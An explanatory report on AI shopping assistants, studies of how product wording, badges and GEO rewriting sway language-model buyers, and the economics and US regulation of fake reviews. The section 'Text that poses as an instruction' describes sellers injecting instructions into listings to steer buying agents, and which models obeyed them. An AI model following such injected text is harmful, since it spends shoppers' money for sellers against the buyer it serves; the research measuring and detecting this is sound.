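A review summary describes one product, while a shopping assistant compares many to answer a broader request, such as one for a quiet kettle under £40. It may recommend a product or even order it, and the shopper may never see the listings or reviews the assistant used.

### From a request to a recommendation

The assistant turns a shopper's request into one or more searches of one shop's catalogue or the web. Software then gives a language model the request and text from the listings, reviews and articles it finds. The model ranks the products or writes a recommendation. Some assistants, known as agents, can also put the item in a basket and pay for it.

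Shoppers see little of this process. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results, three times each. The study also sent the questions to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to software developers, which reports its searches. That version retrieved an average of 37 pages per question and cited about three of them. The data do not show how much the uncited pages influenced the answers.

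The assistants also differed in how firmly they gave advice. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

More than 400 million customers used Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the 12 months to autumn 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Interactions with it rose by 570% in a year. The customer total does not separate regular users from people who asked one question.

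Assistants from other companies have had less success on Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that few customers do much shopping through them because the experience is "still not great". But Amazon has an interest in these assistants doing poorly, and it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its store in September, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. Meta says shopping is Muse's most common use. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that, across all shops, 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

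### One reader for many buyers

Suppose 1,000 shoppers are choosing between two equally good pairs of headphones at the same price, and would split evenly between them. One seller adds a sentence to its listing calling the headphones a best-seller. If the sentence sways one in ten of the other product's buyers, the seller gains 50 customers. If all 1,000 shoppers have the same assistant choose for them, and the sentence makes it pick that seller's headphones, the seller gains 500.

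A single sentence in a listing can determine which product an AI model picks. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications. One listing also included the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers," and the model picked that product in all 144 trials.

Sellers can also experiment more cheaply on a model than on people. They can show a model thousands of versions for a few dollars to learn which wording persuades it, whereas testing wording on people requires publishing it and waiting for sales.

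However, assistants' recommendations are less uniform than the headphone example implies. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The average was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are underestimates because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

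Wording that works on one model may also stop working when the company updates that model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash made it favor products in the top row of a page instead of the bottom row, and changed which products it bought.

### Position, ratings and badges

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop whose search page showed eight products, copied from real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page by shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Three models from 2025 each looked at the page and bought one item.

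The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of buying product j is:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2} + \dots + e^{U_8}}$$

U is a score that adds up the effects of a product's price, rating, position and other features. For Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being purchased would then have a 24% chance. The table shows how that 10% chance changes for each model.

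| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position mattered as much as badges for some models. When shown eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

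Timing can matter in the same way. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, AI agents ordered meals and building work from other AI agents representing businesses. The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, so a business gained more from replying quickly than from making a better offer.

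Because these models respond strongly to ratings, shopping assistants can pass on the effects of fake reviews. Doubling a product's number of reviews would have let the seller charge 17% to 37% more without losing sales to these models. Sellers buy higher ratings and more reviews in the refund trade, and an assistant that reads ratings without checking the reviewers makes each paid review more valuable.

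### Rewriting a page so that assistants choose it

Many sellers now edit their pages to appear in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of this editing is honest. For example, a seller of a quiet kettle might add its noise level to a page that left it out, which helps both the assistant and the buyer.

Allouah and colleagues tested this kind of editing. They gave a model acting for one seller information on the competing products and their sales, and told it to rewrite that seller's description without inventing features. They then compared 200 purchases before each change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large ones, including a gain of 23.6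 points for a phone case.

General rewriting methods do worse than rewrites tailored to a product. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested rewriting methods in six subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area produced a significant improvement. The gains also shrank as more sellers used the methods, since only one product can come first.

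Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of 2026 models in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product page for each. The versions had the same specifications, almost the same price and seven reviews with the same ratings. One kept the original text, and the researchers rewrote the others using five existing GEO methods. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six pages, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same text without web access.

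The table shows how often four of the six versions came first. If wording made no difference, each would come first about 17% of the time.

| System | Original | CORE | E-GEO | Added statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 2.5% | 76.3% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 66.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok in Expert mode | 0% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.9% | 2.6% | 41.0% | 1.3% |

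CORE, the most successful method, adds text to a page, asks a model to rank the products and revises the text until the ranking improves. In this test, the last revisions used ChatGPT's rankings, which gave CORE an advantage with ChatGPT. But Gemini and Grok, whose rankings were not used, also put CORE's page first about two thirds of the time. Claude usually ranked it last.

These results probably overstate what an honest seller can achieve. The six versions described the same product, so they differed mainly in wording, whereas real competitors differ in price and quality. The methods also rewrote customers' reviews, which an honest seller cannot do.

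The gains also depended on presentation. When all prices were equal, Gemini put CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands if the researchers shuffled the links for each brand, but for less than 30% if they used either of two fixed orders. When ChatGPT had to find the products from a brand's main page, CORE's share fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. An assistant searching the whole web might not find the page.

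### Claims the assistant cannot check

The best-seller sentence is harmless if 10,000 people bought the headphones. A model that sees only the listing cannot verify the claim, so it works equally well whether true or false.

Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of such claims by raising the price of the product that carried the claim until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials in which seven models, most of them from before 2026, chose headphones and coffee machines. The table shows the price increase that each sentence offset for headphones.

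| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, a claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Vague praise was worth almost nothing. Relevance also had some effect on the models. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for an endorsement that suited the product.

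A model can have a low figure even if the claim influenced it. Claude Sonnet favoured an endorsement when prices were equal, but it reacts so strongly to price that even a small increase outweighed the endorsement. Amazon's Nova Micro reacts weakly to price and kept choosing some products at more than double the price.

Some false claims are easier to catch. Statistics Addition, one of the GEO methods Kong and colleagues tested, prompts a model to add compelling figures and allows it to invent them. One page gained an "18% improvement in heat retention" that appeared nowhere in the product's specifications. On ChatGPT, pages with added statistics ranked about two places above the originals on average, but seldom came first.

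The researchers then had another model compare the numbers in each description with the specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics and six of the other 320 rewritten ones. Its results matched the majority view of three human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they checked. Moving flagged products to the bottom of the rankings removed the benefit of made-up numbers. But the check covers only numerical claims in descriptions, and it relies on the specifications, which a dishonest seller can also falsify.

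### Text that poses as an instruction

Sellers can also use prompt injection, which means putting text in a listing that a person would ignore but the model may follow as a command. This can work because the model receives the shopper's request and the seller's page as one long text, and may not reliably distinguish the request from instructions on the page.

Bansal and colleagues compared this tactic with older forms of deception. In their simulated market, some businesses claimed awards they had not won, invented customer reviews or spread fear about competitors, while others put instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strongest injected instructions won a restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments from Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small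 models that anyone can download, businesses that injected instructions often received every payment. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and invented reviews.

The newer and larger models therefore resisted crude deception better. Kong's team's results suggest that resistance to ordinary persuasive wording has not improved in the same way, since GPT-6 strongly favoured one style of rewriting. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, and Kong's team did not test injected instructions.

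Marketplaces are well placed to block such text because every listing passes through their systems. Kong's team screened all submitted pages for malicious content aimed at AI systems, then reviewed the remaining files by hand. Nobody does this for the web as a whole, so assistants that search it need their own defences.

Detecting manipulation looks feasible. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of raising a product's rank, from honest rewriting to attacks computed from a model's internal workings. For every effective method, a language model acting as judge could tell the altered text from unaltered text. But a filter that penalised all text flagged this way could also penalise sellers who had honestly improved their descriptions.

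### Review sites as sources

Assistants that search the web also draw on reviews from outside the marketplace. In a March 2026 study for Trustpilot, the marketing agency Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands on four AI platforms. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site, according to Business Quarter. In a separate survey for Trustpilot, 88% of British respondents who use AI for commercial research said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review platforms. The survey covered 504 people who already rely on reviews when they shop, so it probably overstates trust among shoppers generally.

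Trustpilot has a commercial interest in these findings, because businesses will pay more for its services if they believe that assistants rely on it. In September 2026, it launched tools to help businesses appear in AI search (Trustpilot, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Trustpilot is embedding its reviews inside Shopify stores* that a partnership with Shopify lets merchants display Trustpilot reviews in their stores, and that clicks from AI services have risen by 1,490%.

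In independent research on physical products, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that professional publications and product-review sites made up 57% of the sources ChatGPT displayed and 45% of Gemini's. The technology sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide appeared most often in ChatGPT's answers, and PCMag in Gemini's. AI Overviews relied more on Reddit and YouTube. These findings are compatible with Trustpilot's, because Trustpilot mainly rates companies and its study compared the site only with other review sites.

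Still, if assistants do cite Trustpilot often when people ask about a company, fake reviews there can influence shoppers who never visit the site. For example, if an assistant repeated only the score of the company that Which? invented, shoppers would not see the reviewers' profiles, where a suspicious reader could have noticed signs of the scheme.

### What an assistant can do for the buyer

An assistant can also read far more than a shopper would. At 45 tokens each, 5,000 reviews come to 225,000 tokens, which would have cost about three cents to process with GPT-4o mini at July 2024 prices. A buyer worried about leaks could ask about them and find complaints that a summary of the most common themes left out. An assistant could also compare a seller's description with the pictures, specifications and the same product's page on another site.

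Assistants may serve buyers better than a marketplace's own defaults. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among sellers of the same product on Amazon. The models gave more weight to ratings and price, while Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller strongly favoured goods that Amazon sold or shipped. When asked, the models also gave priority to particular factors, such as fast delivery.

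In Microsoft's simulated market, most agents running on commercial models did better for their customers than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that offered the right items. When the software gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

However, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from three to 100. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) similarly found that most agents decided quickly instead of scrolling down the page or otherwise gathering more information, so a shopping assistant may not read every review even if it can.

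An assistant that reads every review can still fail to recognise the fake ones. Even a model that is good at identifying AI text would miss the many fakes that people write. An assistant could instead look for suspicious products that share reviewers if the marketplace let it collect the data. Marketplaces can refuse, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse.

Amazon's own assistant has better access, including to the shopper's order history, but the company earns money from commissions and advertising. Independent assistants may have similar conflicts of interest, since OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. In the mock shop, the models were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", which is better for buyers than for companies that sell advertising.

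## Effects on sales, prices and buyers' trust

An AI assistant that favours highly rated products makes fake reviews more valuable, but sellers were paying for them long before such assistants existed because the reviews also influenced human shoppers. The best measurements of fake reviews' effects date from 2019 and 2020, when people wrote most of the text. The findings probably also apply to AI-written fakes, since shoppers can barely tell them from human-written ones.

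### During a review-buying campaign

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers sought five-star reviews in private Facebook groups. The network method for finding dishonest sellers was built on the same products. Research assistants recorded the dates of each seller's first and last posts. The researchers tracked the products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon and compared them with those of 2,714 competing products.

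Few of the products were new or badly rated. When their sellers first asked for fake reviews, the typical product had been on Amazon for five months and had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars. Earlier fake-review campaigns that the team did not observe may have raised some of those ratings.

Once a paid-review campaign began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, their average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the product moved up Amazon's search results. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20, but these figures include the paid reviewers' own orders. The products had been getting about six reviews a week, so if most of the extra reviews were paid for, the orders behind them could account for much of the increase in sales. Sellers also advertised more during campaigns and cut their prices slightly.

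To isolate the effect of the reviews, the team used Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020. Seventy-four products started their campaigns around that time and gained almost no reviews, while the other 1,307 kept most of theirs for a while. The 74 products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, meaning that their sales fell, while the others' rank numbers fell by about 16%. By this comparison, fake reviews that stayed up lowered a product's rank number by about 31%. The paper reports 45.5%, but its coefficient, −0.375 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to 31%.

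The comparison is imperfect because the unlucky products were older and had lower ratings, although the team used statistical matching to reduce these differences. Mid-March 2020 was also when the pandemic began to change what people bought. The team repeated the test with dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later and found no such effect. This suggests that the method does not produce false effects, but it cannot rule out another cause specific to March.

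Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought reviews. Its deletions seem well targeted, since the deleted reviews had higher star ratings and more photographs than those it kept. But reviews were deleted more than 100 days after they appeared, on average, while most review-buying campaigns lasted less than a month. Products also kept most of their gains in search ranking for at least two months after the campaign ended.

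### When the buying stopped

Sales declined after the last Facebook post, so the campaigns did not start a lasting cycle of purchases and genuine praise. The average rating of new reviews fell below its pre-campaign level, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their campaigns began, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after sellers stopped buying reviews. These one-star reviews also focused more on product quality than other one-star reviews did.

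Ratings fell after sellers stopped buying reviews, and one-star reviews increased most among new products. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be a form of advertising. Shoppers are reluctant to buy a product with no reviews, so the maker of a good one might buy a few to get started and then earn real ones. If that were the usual pattern, ratings would have held up after the buying stopped, including among new products, which have the strongest reason to buy reviews.

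The fall in ratings may exaggerate how bad the products were. A customer who expected a 4.5-star kettle may give one star to a kettle that deserves three. And if unobserved campaigns had already inflated a product's earlier rating, a later fall below that level could be a return to the rating it deserved. In both cases, though, customers got something worse than the reviews had led them to expect.

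Sellers of cheaply made products also have more to gain from fake reviews. Suppose two kettles each sell for $25 and Amazon's commission is 8%. If a kettle costs $15 to make, its seller spends about $19 on each fake review, including sales tax and PayPal's fee, and earns $8 on each genuine sale, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the kettle costs $20 to make, a review costs about $24 and a genuine sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

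### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews also affect honest sellers and shoppers who never buy the products they promote. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) uses the same 1,500 products to simulate Amazon without fake reviews. It separates the effect of misinformation, which makes bad products look good so that people buy them, from that of mistrust, which makes shoppers discount every good rating, including those of honest sellers.

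In the model, a product's quality is the chance that an honest customer gives it five stars. After removing the reviews that probably came from paid reviewers, the team estimated an average quality of 41% for products whose sellers bought reviews and 64% for the rest.

Fake reviews can hide that gap. Suppose 38 of a product's 100 reviews are fake five-star reviews, and 41% of the 62 genuine ones give five stars. The product then has about 63 five-star reviews, almost as many as an average product with 100 genuine reviews.

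A trusting shopper would take the 63% at face value. A suspicious shopper who cannot tell which sellers cheat would average two possibilities:

$$E[q \mid R] = P(F \mid R)\,E[q \mid R, F] + \bigl(1 - P(F \mid R)\bigr)R$$

Here q is the product's quality, R is its rating (the share of reviews with five stars) and F means that the seller bought reviews. If the shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller did so, the expected quality is 0.4 × 41% + 0.6 × 63%, or about 54%. This estimate is 13 points too high for a product with bought reviews (41%) and 9 points too low for one with the same rating and no bought reviews (63%).

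The 40% comes from a July 2023 survey experiment in which 401 people viewed Amazon product pages and estimated how likely each seller was to have bought reviews. Their estimates averaged 42% for sellers who had bought reviews and 39% for the others. Another 100 people could also read a sample of reviews, and did so 86% of the time. Their estimates were no better, averaging 35.2% for sellers who had bought reviews and 34.8% for the others.

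These answers are only a rough measure of belief, because the payment scheme rewarded extreme answers over honest ones. A participant who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would earn 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. Many participants evidently did not take advantage of this.

### What the simulations found

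The team estimated how demand responded to price and expected quality, then simulated the market with each effect alone and with both together, letting sellers change their prices in response. The table compares each simulation with a market with no fakes, where shoppers trust reviews.

| Change | Misinformation only | Mistrust only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold by sellers who bought reviews | +27.6% | −3.0% | +25.4% |
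| Units sold by honest sellers | −2.6% | −1.5% | −4.1% |
| Average price of products with bought reviews | +$0.75 | −$0.10 | +$0.66 |
| Average price of honest products | −$0.11 | −$0.04 | −$0.15 |
| Honest sellers' profits | −3.2% | −1.7% | −4.9% |
| Shoppers' welfare | −0.8% | +0.15% | −0.7% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

In a later version of the study, sellers who bought reviews gained 27.2% in unit sales and honest sellers lost 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

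Nearly all the harm to shoppers comes from misinformation, which leads them to buy worse products. Mistrust causes mostly small mistakes, such as choosing a slightly less suitable kettle. It also helps shoppers a little, because sellers of good kettles who cannot stand out through ratings have to compete on price. Honest sellers lose from both misinformation and mistrust. If Amazon removed every fake but shoppers remained suspicious, honest sellers would still earn 1.7% less than in a trusting market.

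The average loss to shoppers is small. The 2024 draft puts it at 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another, or at most 1% of the price of a typical product. Shoppers who bought a bad product because of the fakes lost more.

One of these simulated results has not appeared in the observed data. In the model, sellers who buy reviews charge more, but He and colleagues saw prices fall by a little over 1% when campaigns began. A seller might discount a product during the campaign and raise the price later, but the data do not show this. The simulation covers products that compete directly with ones whose sellers are known to have bought reviews, so the loss for honest sellers across Amazon as a whole is probably smaller.

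### Amazon's incentives

Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fakes up, and the simulations are relevant to that question. Amazon earns a commission on sales, so it gains when misinformation leads people to spend more and loses when mistrust makes them spend less.

The 2024 draft gives conflicting results for the overall effect of fake reviews on Amazon's revenue. The text reports a slight rise, but the results table shows a 1% fall. The abstract of the August 2025 version by Gandhi and colleagues agrees with the table, saying that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform".

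Even so, Amazon may have little reason to remove fake reviews quietly. According to the table, its revenue would fall by another 0.8% if it deleted every fake and shoppers stayed as suspicious as before. If shoppers noticed and trusted reviews again, its revenue would rise by about 1%. Amazon would profit most if shoppers trusted reviews that were still partly fake. The researchers doubt this could last, because shoppers would eventually notice that highly rated products kept disappointing them.

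### The cost of getting caught

A seller's gains from fake reviews depend on shoppers not finding out. A business that buys positive reviews can lose its good reputation and its customers' trust, according to George Mason University research covered in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). The research appears to be accounting professor Yi Cao's work, which George Mason University (2026) announced in August. Cao examined how much a business suffers when it is caught manipulating its reputation on a platform like Yelp.

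This is compatible with the sales gains on Amazon because the two studies concern different situations. Amazon deleted reviews without telling shoppers that the seller had bought them, and often after the campaign had ended. Yelp and Tripadvisor sometimes post a public alert on the page of a business they have caught with fake reviews. In *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, Watson, Matherly and Kirmani found that consumers penalise businesses with these alerts, while the platform's reputation improves.

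The profit from cheating therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a campaign raises sales by 25%, while a public alert would halve them for the same length of time. Buying reviews is then profitable on average if the chance of an alert is below one in three. Platforms can make cheating less profitable by catching more cheats or by making the penalty more visible. Public alerts could also reduce the mistrust that costs Amazon money, because they show shoppers that someone is checking.

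Fake complaints about a competitor are a worse investment on Amazon. The attacker pays full price for the rival's product and gets none of it back, and customers who leave the rival may go to a third seller. Complaints may even help the target. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) found that manipulated reviews, even negative ones, raised an app's sales ranking in Apple's App Store within a week. This finding may not apply to restaurants or clinics, where posting a complaint costs almost nothing and a low rating is more noticeable.

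### What people say about reviews

In a January 2026 survey by Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops, 84% of Americans said they trust reviews, and a third said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier. People seem much warier when asked about fakes. When Gandhi and colleagues asked participants how many of 100 randomly chosen Amazon products had sellers who bought reviews, the average answer was 31.

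People can suspect that many reviews are fake and still trust reviews without contradicting themselves. Even in a market where many sellers of bad products buy praise, a favourable review gives a shopper some information. Survey respondents who say they trust reviews may mean that they believe every review, or only that they find reviews more useful than the seller's description.

In another survey, by YouGov for Yelp, 88% of review readers opposed AI-generated reviews and 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or paid-for reviews, according to BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026). Yelp has an interest in this result because it bans AI-written reviews and presents itself as strict. The 83% figure also applies only when people know about the fake reviews, and shoppers seldom find out unless a platform or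 a regulator tells them.

Without such a warning, people mostly assume that reviews are real. In five experiments between 2018 and 2023, participants who classified reviews as real or fake showed a "truth bias", the tendency to believe information unless there is strong evidence against it (University of South Florida, 2025).

### What people do

Experiments with real choices give a better idea of how trust affects purchases. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in Britain shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each chose one of five equally priced products, of which one was inferior, one superior and three average. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw fake reviews.

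Fake reviews made people about seven percentage points more likely to choose the inferior product, according to Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022). The researchers estimated a loss of about 12 cents per dollar spent. The Amazon simulation found a much smaller loss, 1% or less, probably because everyone in the affected groups here saw a heavily promoted bad product among only five options. On Amazon, most purchases are of products without fake reviews, and lower prices on those offset some of the harm.

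The fakes had a smaller effect on participants who distrusted reviews, so in this experiment people's stated trust did predict their choices. But shoppers who ignore ratings out of distrust may miss the best product when the reviews are honest. Knapp, in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, shows with a mathematical model that raising awareness of fakes can have opposite effects on naive shoppers and on those who already know about them. Teaching everyone to be suspicious might therefore help some shoppers and harm others.

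Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted* (2026) describes a commentary arguing that consumers, platforms and businesses should evaluate reviews more carefully. The evidence that shoppers can do this is poor. In the 2024 study, participants who read reviews expected them to help but could not tell dishonest sellers from honest ones.

Experiments on ChatGPT reviews and car summaries showed that AI labels affect people, but that their reactions vary with context. Surveying people only on whether they approve of AI reviews would miss these differences.

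### What has been measured since ChatGPT

The main evidence on sales predates generative AI. Sellers in both Amazon studies bought their reviews in 2019 and 2020, although Gandhi and colleagues measured shoppers' suspicions in 2023. Akesson and colleagues presented their results by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. The App Store paper came out in 2026, but the journal's reference number dates the manuscript to 2022, so its data probably predate ChatGPT too.

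Newer studies have measured reactions to AI labels and the effects of AI summaries. Zhai and Ching come closest to measuring how fake reviews affect sales. They found that suspect products climbed Amazon's sales rankings after the company introduced AI summaries. Nobody seems to have compared sales of products with fake reviews written by a language model to sales of products with fake reviews written by people.

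The older studies suggest that free AI-written text alone would not make Amazon sellers buy many more reviews, since writing is a small part of the cost. The effect on trust could be larger. The simulations suggest that if shoppers come to believe AI has filled the site with fake reviews, honest sellers and Amazon would lose money even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

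## Laws on fake reviews and their enforcement

A seller who loses sales to a competitor's bought reviews can rarely prove it, because the competitor arranged them through a broker and a private chat and paid by PayPal. A regulator can demand the chat and payment records and punish the competitor. General laws against misleading consumers have long covered fake reviews. Since 2022, the European Union, the United States and Britain have also banned them specifically, so regulators no longer have to argue in each case that the practice is deceptive.

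These bans depend on whether a review is honest, and they apply equally to reviews written by people and by language models. The EU and China also have rules on labelling AI content, which cover AI-written text whether or not it is true.

### What the American rule bans

On 8 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency in the United States, first announced that it was considering a rule on reviews and testimonials. The final *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024; 16 CFR Part 465) took effect on 21 October 2024.

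Its central provision covers reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. A business may not write, create or sell such a review. If it knew or should have known that the review was false, it also may not buy one about its own products, or get one from its managers, employees or agents, or their immediate relatives, to post on another company's site.

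The provision also covers testimonials, which are advertising messages that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of a customer or celebrity. If a seller copies a customer's review into an advertisement, the review becomes a testimonial and the seller can be liable for it.

Another provision bans rewarding people for reviews on the condition, stated or implied, that they are positive or negative. FTC staff give the example of a restaurant that offers a $5 coupon to customers who describe how much they loved their visit. A business may still give away products in return for honest reviews, as sellers do through Amazon's Vine programme, but hiding the reward could break the broader FTC Act.

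The FTC's ban on paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment matters most for the refund trade on Amazon, in which sellers refund buyers in exchange for reviews. The ban on false reviews concerns the reviewer's experience, and FTC staff say it does not apply to someone who merely claims to like a product they dislike. A paid reviewer who slept on a neck pillow, disliked it and called it wonderful may therefore not have written a false review in the legal sense. But a seller who refunded the pillow on condition of a five-star review has clearly paid for positive sentiment.

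Officers and managers who review their own company's products must disclose their position where readers can see it without clicking or hovering. A business may not present a review site it controls as independent. It may not buy fake followers, likes or views to exaggerate its influence for commercial purposes.

The rule also prohibits using groundless legal threats, physical threats or knowingly false public accusations to stop a review or get it removed. A business that hides negative reviews may not claim that the ones it displays are all or most of those it received. In one investigation, the FTC learned of more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews.

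However, the rule would not stop a business from offering a customer £300 to delete a complaint, as the London law firm did. FTC staff say only that paying people to remove truthful reviews may break the FTC Act.

There is no section 465.3 because, in January 2024, the FTC dropped the ban on review hijacking it had planned to put there. In review hijacking, a seller makes reviews of one product appear to be about a substantially different one.

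### How the rule treats AI

The rule does not mention AI, but in a footnote to its explanation, the FTC states that the rule covers AI-generated reviews and that the agency hopes to deter people from using AI to write fake reviews. It had already cited AI tools as one reason for thinking fake reviews were common.

Under this rule, the Singapore car-detailing firm that used ChatGPT to write reviews under its customers' names would have been liable, because the FTC treats an invented review as misrepresenting the supposed reviewer's experience. A customer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an account of a real meal would not break the rule, which in any case does not hold ordinary consumers liable for what they write in reviews.

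The first draft of the FTC's rule on fake reviews would have banned any testimonial by a person who does not exist. Trade associations objected that this would ban harmless satire. The FTC doubted that much satire was at risk, but it limited the ban to material misrepresentations, partly to avoid outlawing virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise products. A company may therefore use an AI avatar in an advertisement as long as the testimonial behind it is true, but it may not use a celebrity's avatar to praise a product without the celebrity's agreement if reasonable viewers would think the celebrity had endorsed it.

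### What a business has to know

A business that writes or sells a false review breaks the rule regardless of what it knew, but one that buys a false review breaks it only if it knew or should have known that the review was false. FTC staff say businesses have no general duty to investigate but must not ignore clear warning signs. For example, a company that hires an agency to hand out free samples and collect reviews should become suspicious if the reviews appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, arrive in unusually large numbers or describe the wrong product.

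To fine a business for breaking the rule, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew that its conduct was deceptive or unfair and that the rule prohibited it, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. A business that breaks the rule without such knowledge may still have to compensate customers.

Businesses disagreed about the "should have known" standard when the FTC consulted them. Amazon argued that it was too vague about what businesses had to do, and proposed "knew or consciously avoided" instead. One industry group warned that the threat of fines would lead businesses to publish far fewer reviews. The Transparency Company supported the standard. The FTC kept it, pointing out that fines already required a higher level of knowledge.

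Generative AI may make it harder to prove that a buyer of fake reviews should have known they were fake. A broker who gives a language model the product's details will rarely publish a review of the wrong product, and can schedule the reviews to appear gradually. The buyer would then see fewer warning signs, although an offer of a hundred five-star reviews for $400 is itself a warning sign.

### Sites that only host reviews

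Amazon, Google and Yelp are not liable under the FTC's rule for fake reviews that other people post on their sites. The FTC exempts "consumer review hosting", which it defines as providing the technology that lets consumers see reviews other consumers have submitted. The exemption still applies if a site asks customers for reviews or calculates an average star rating. A host has no duty to screen reviews or contact reviewers. It loses this protection for any false review that it wrote or knowingly bought.

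The FTC exempted review hosts even if they do nothing to find or remove fake reviews. Three industry groups had asked for less, wanting protection only for hosts with reasonable processes for doing so. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted explicit restrictions on review platforms. The FTC replied that this was outside the scope of a rule aimed at people whose conduct is inarguably deceptive or unfair.

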